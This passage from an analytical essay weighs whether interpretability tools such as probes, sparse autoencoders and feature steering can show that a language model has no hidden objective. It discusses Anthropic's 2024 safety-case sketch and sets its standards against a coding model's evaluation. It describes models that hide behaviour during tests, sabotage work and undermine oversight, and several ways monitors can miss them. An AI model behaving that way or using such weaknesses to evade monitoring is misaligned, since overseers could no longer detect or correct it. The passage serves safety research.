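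Evidence from inside the model would be valuable for that reason, but it doesn't follow that current tools provide it. Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap alone. They also consider the objection that their proposal would replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, and answer it by combining three kinds of evidence: a probe, an intervention on the components behind a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They would require the probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out examples.

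Agreement between three methods would be better than one result, but the proposal has two weaknesses. A probe can have a high AUROC and still have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare, as *AgentDecept*'s falsification probe did. The pilot also covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". The absence of a hidden objective is not such a claim, so even a successful pilot would not answer the question that motivates it. Seth and Sankarapu's fallback is easier to accept. If the evidence cannot meet the standard, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support rather than accept a weaker substitute.

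A more modest position treats interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several. Its supporters can accept the limits of behavioural tests described above and still deny that looking inside the model avoids them. Tools miss features, explanations leave out part of the computation, and nobody knows how much of a model an investigator must understand before ruling out deception. Explaining 99% of it would not be enough if the deception were in the remaining 1%. Neel Nanda objected to Cammarata's neuron labels on the grounds that components which look harmless separately may do harm together, and that objection would apply even if the labels covered everything. On this view, interpretability is useful because it catches some problems that other methods miss and makes it harder for a deceptive model to evade all of them at once.

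Both positions accept that a null result from current tools cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. They disagree about whether better tools could change that or whether developers should plan as if they won't. A developer who accepts the modest position would rest the main argument on safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned, and use interpretability to look for reasons to stop.

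That use is also the easiest to defend with current tools, because doubt about whether a probe works weakens it less as an alarm than as reassurance. If the concealment probe has an even chance of working on the model, a detection would multiply the odds of concealment by 6.5, raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.62, while a null result would lower it only to 0.15. A false alarm may also waste only a few days of investigation, whereas false reassurance may lead to deploying a deceptive model.

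Even a probe used only as an alarm needs a known false-alarm rate. If it fired in 30% of honest coding runs, a detection would be almost useless to the evaluators. Developers might also object that they have a reason not to search if the results can only count against their model. Requiring the search addresses part of this problem. Null results can also count as support once the developer has shown that the tool works. In 2024 Anthropic described in some detail what that would take.

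### An argument that would rest on interpretability

In its 2024 sketch, Anthropic imagined a developer that could not rule out that its model was able to sabotage the company's work, hide its behaviour during tests and undermine oversight. Anthropic wrote the argument this developer might make from the model's internals, assuming that the experiments had gone well. In the sketch, the developer trains SAEs on every layer of the model and picks out features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. It monitors those features during use and ends any session in which one becomes active.

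The developer also steers features related to truth to make the model believe it is in an unmonitored deployment, then checks whether it behaves worse. A null result counts as support only if the developer has first shown that the steering changes what the model treats as true in settings close to the real tests. Anthropic's later steering experiment on Mythos Preview used a similar idea, but there was no direct evidence that the steering would expose hidden misbehaviour.

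The sketch sets a far higher standard than the coding model's evaluators have met:

| What the developer in the sketch would show | What the coding model's evaluators have |
|---|---|
| Features of concern were active in every harmful act by three deliberately misaligned models | A probe that caught 30 of 50 planted cases |
| Deactivating those features prevented the harm | 8 deletions instead of 12, and 9 with a random direction |
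| The SAEs had enough data to learn a feature even for a rare planted behaviour | No estimate |
| Investigators caught every model that a red team built to escape them | No red team |
| Nobody used the features in training | No statement from the developer |

The third row addresses missing features. The developer would measure how many examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour reliably, and how often something must appear in the data before an SAE learns a feature for it. It would then train the SAEs on enough data to learn features for behaviours with as few examples as the planted one needs. The reasoning is that a deliberately planted behaviour should need fewer examples than one that arises by accident, so an SAE that could detect planted behaviours should also detect accidental ones.

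The red team in the fourth row would know the investigators' methods but not which features they were monitoring. It would have to plausibly explain how ordinary training or tampered data could produce each model it built, so that it could not win with a fault that would never arise in practice.

Anthropic did not think any of its sketches fully succeeded. A feature for harmful intent may activate whenever the model writes about a fictional villain, so there may be no set of features that is both sensitive and rarely active in ordinary use. Features learned from short texts may stop working after a long chain of reasoning. Steering may disturb the model so much that it can detect the steering. Keeping the features out of training could also be a drawback if training on them turned out to be useful, and Anthropic thought a weaker commitment might be enough.

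Having only three misaligned test models is a further weakness. Even if the features detected all three, they could still miss up to 63% of kinds of misalignment (the 95% upper bound, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 5%). With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a null result could then be as low as 1.5. Each model might provide hundreds of harmful acts, but all would be examples of one kind of misalignment. The red team's models would add more kinds, though Anthropic noted that such models are hard to make and may not be very diverse. It also left open what should happen if the red team won one round and the investigators then improved their methods and won all the rest.
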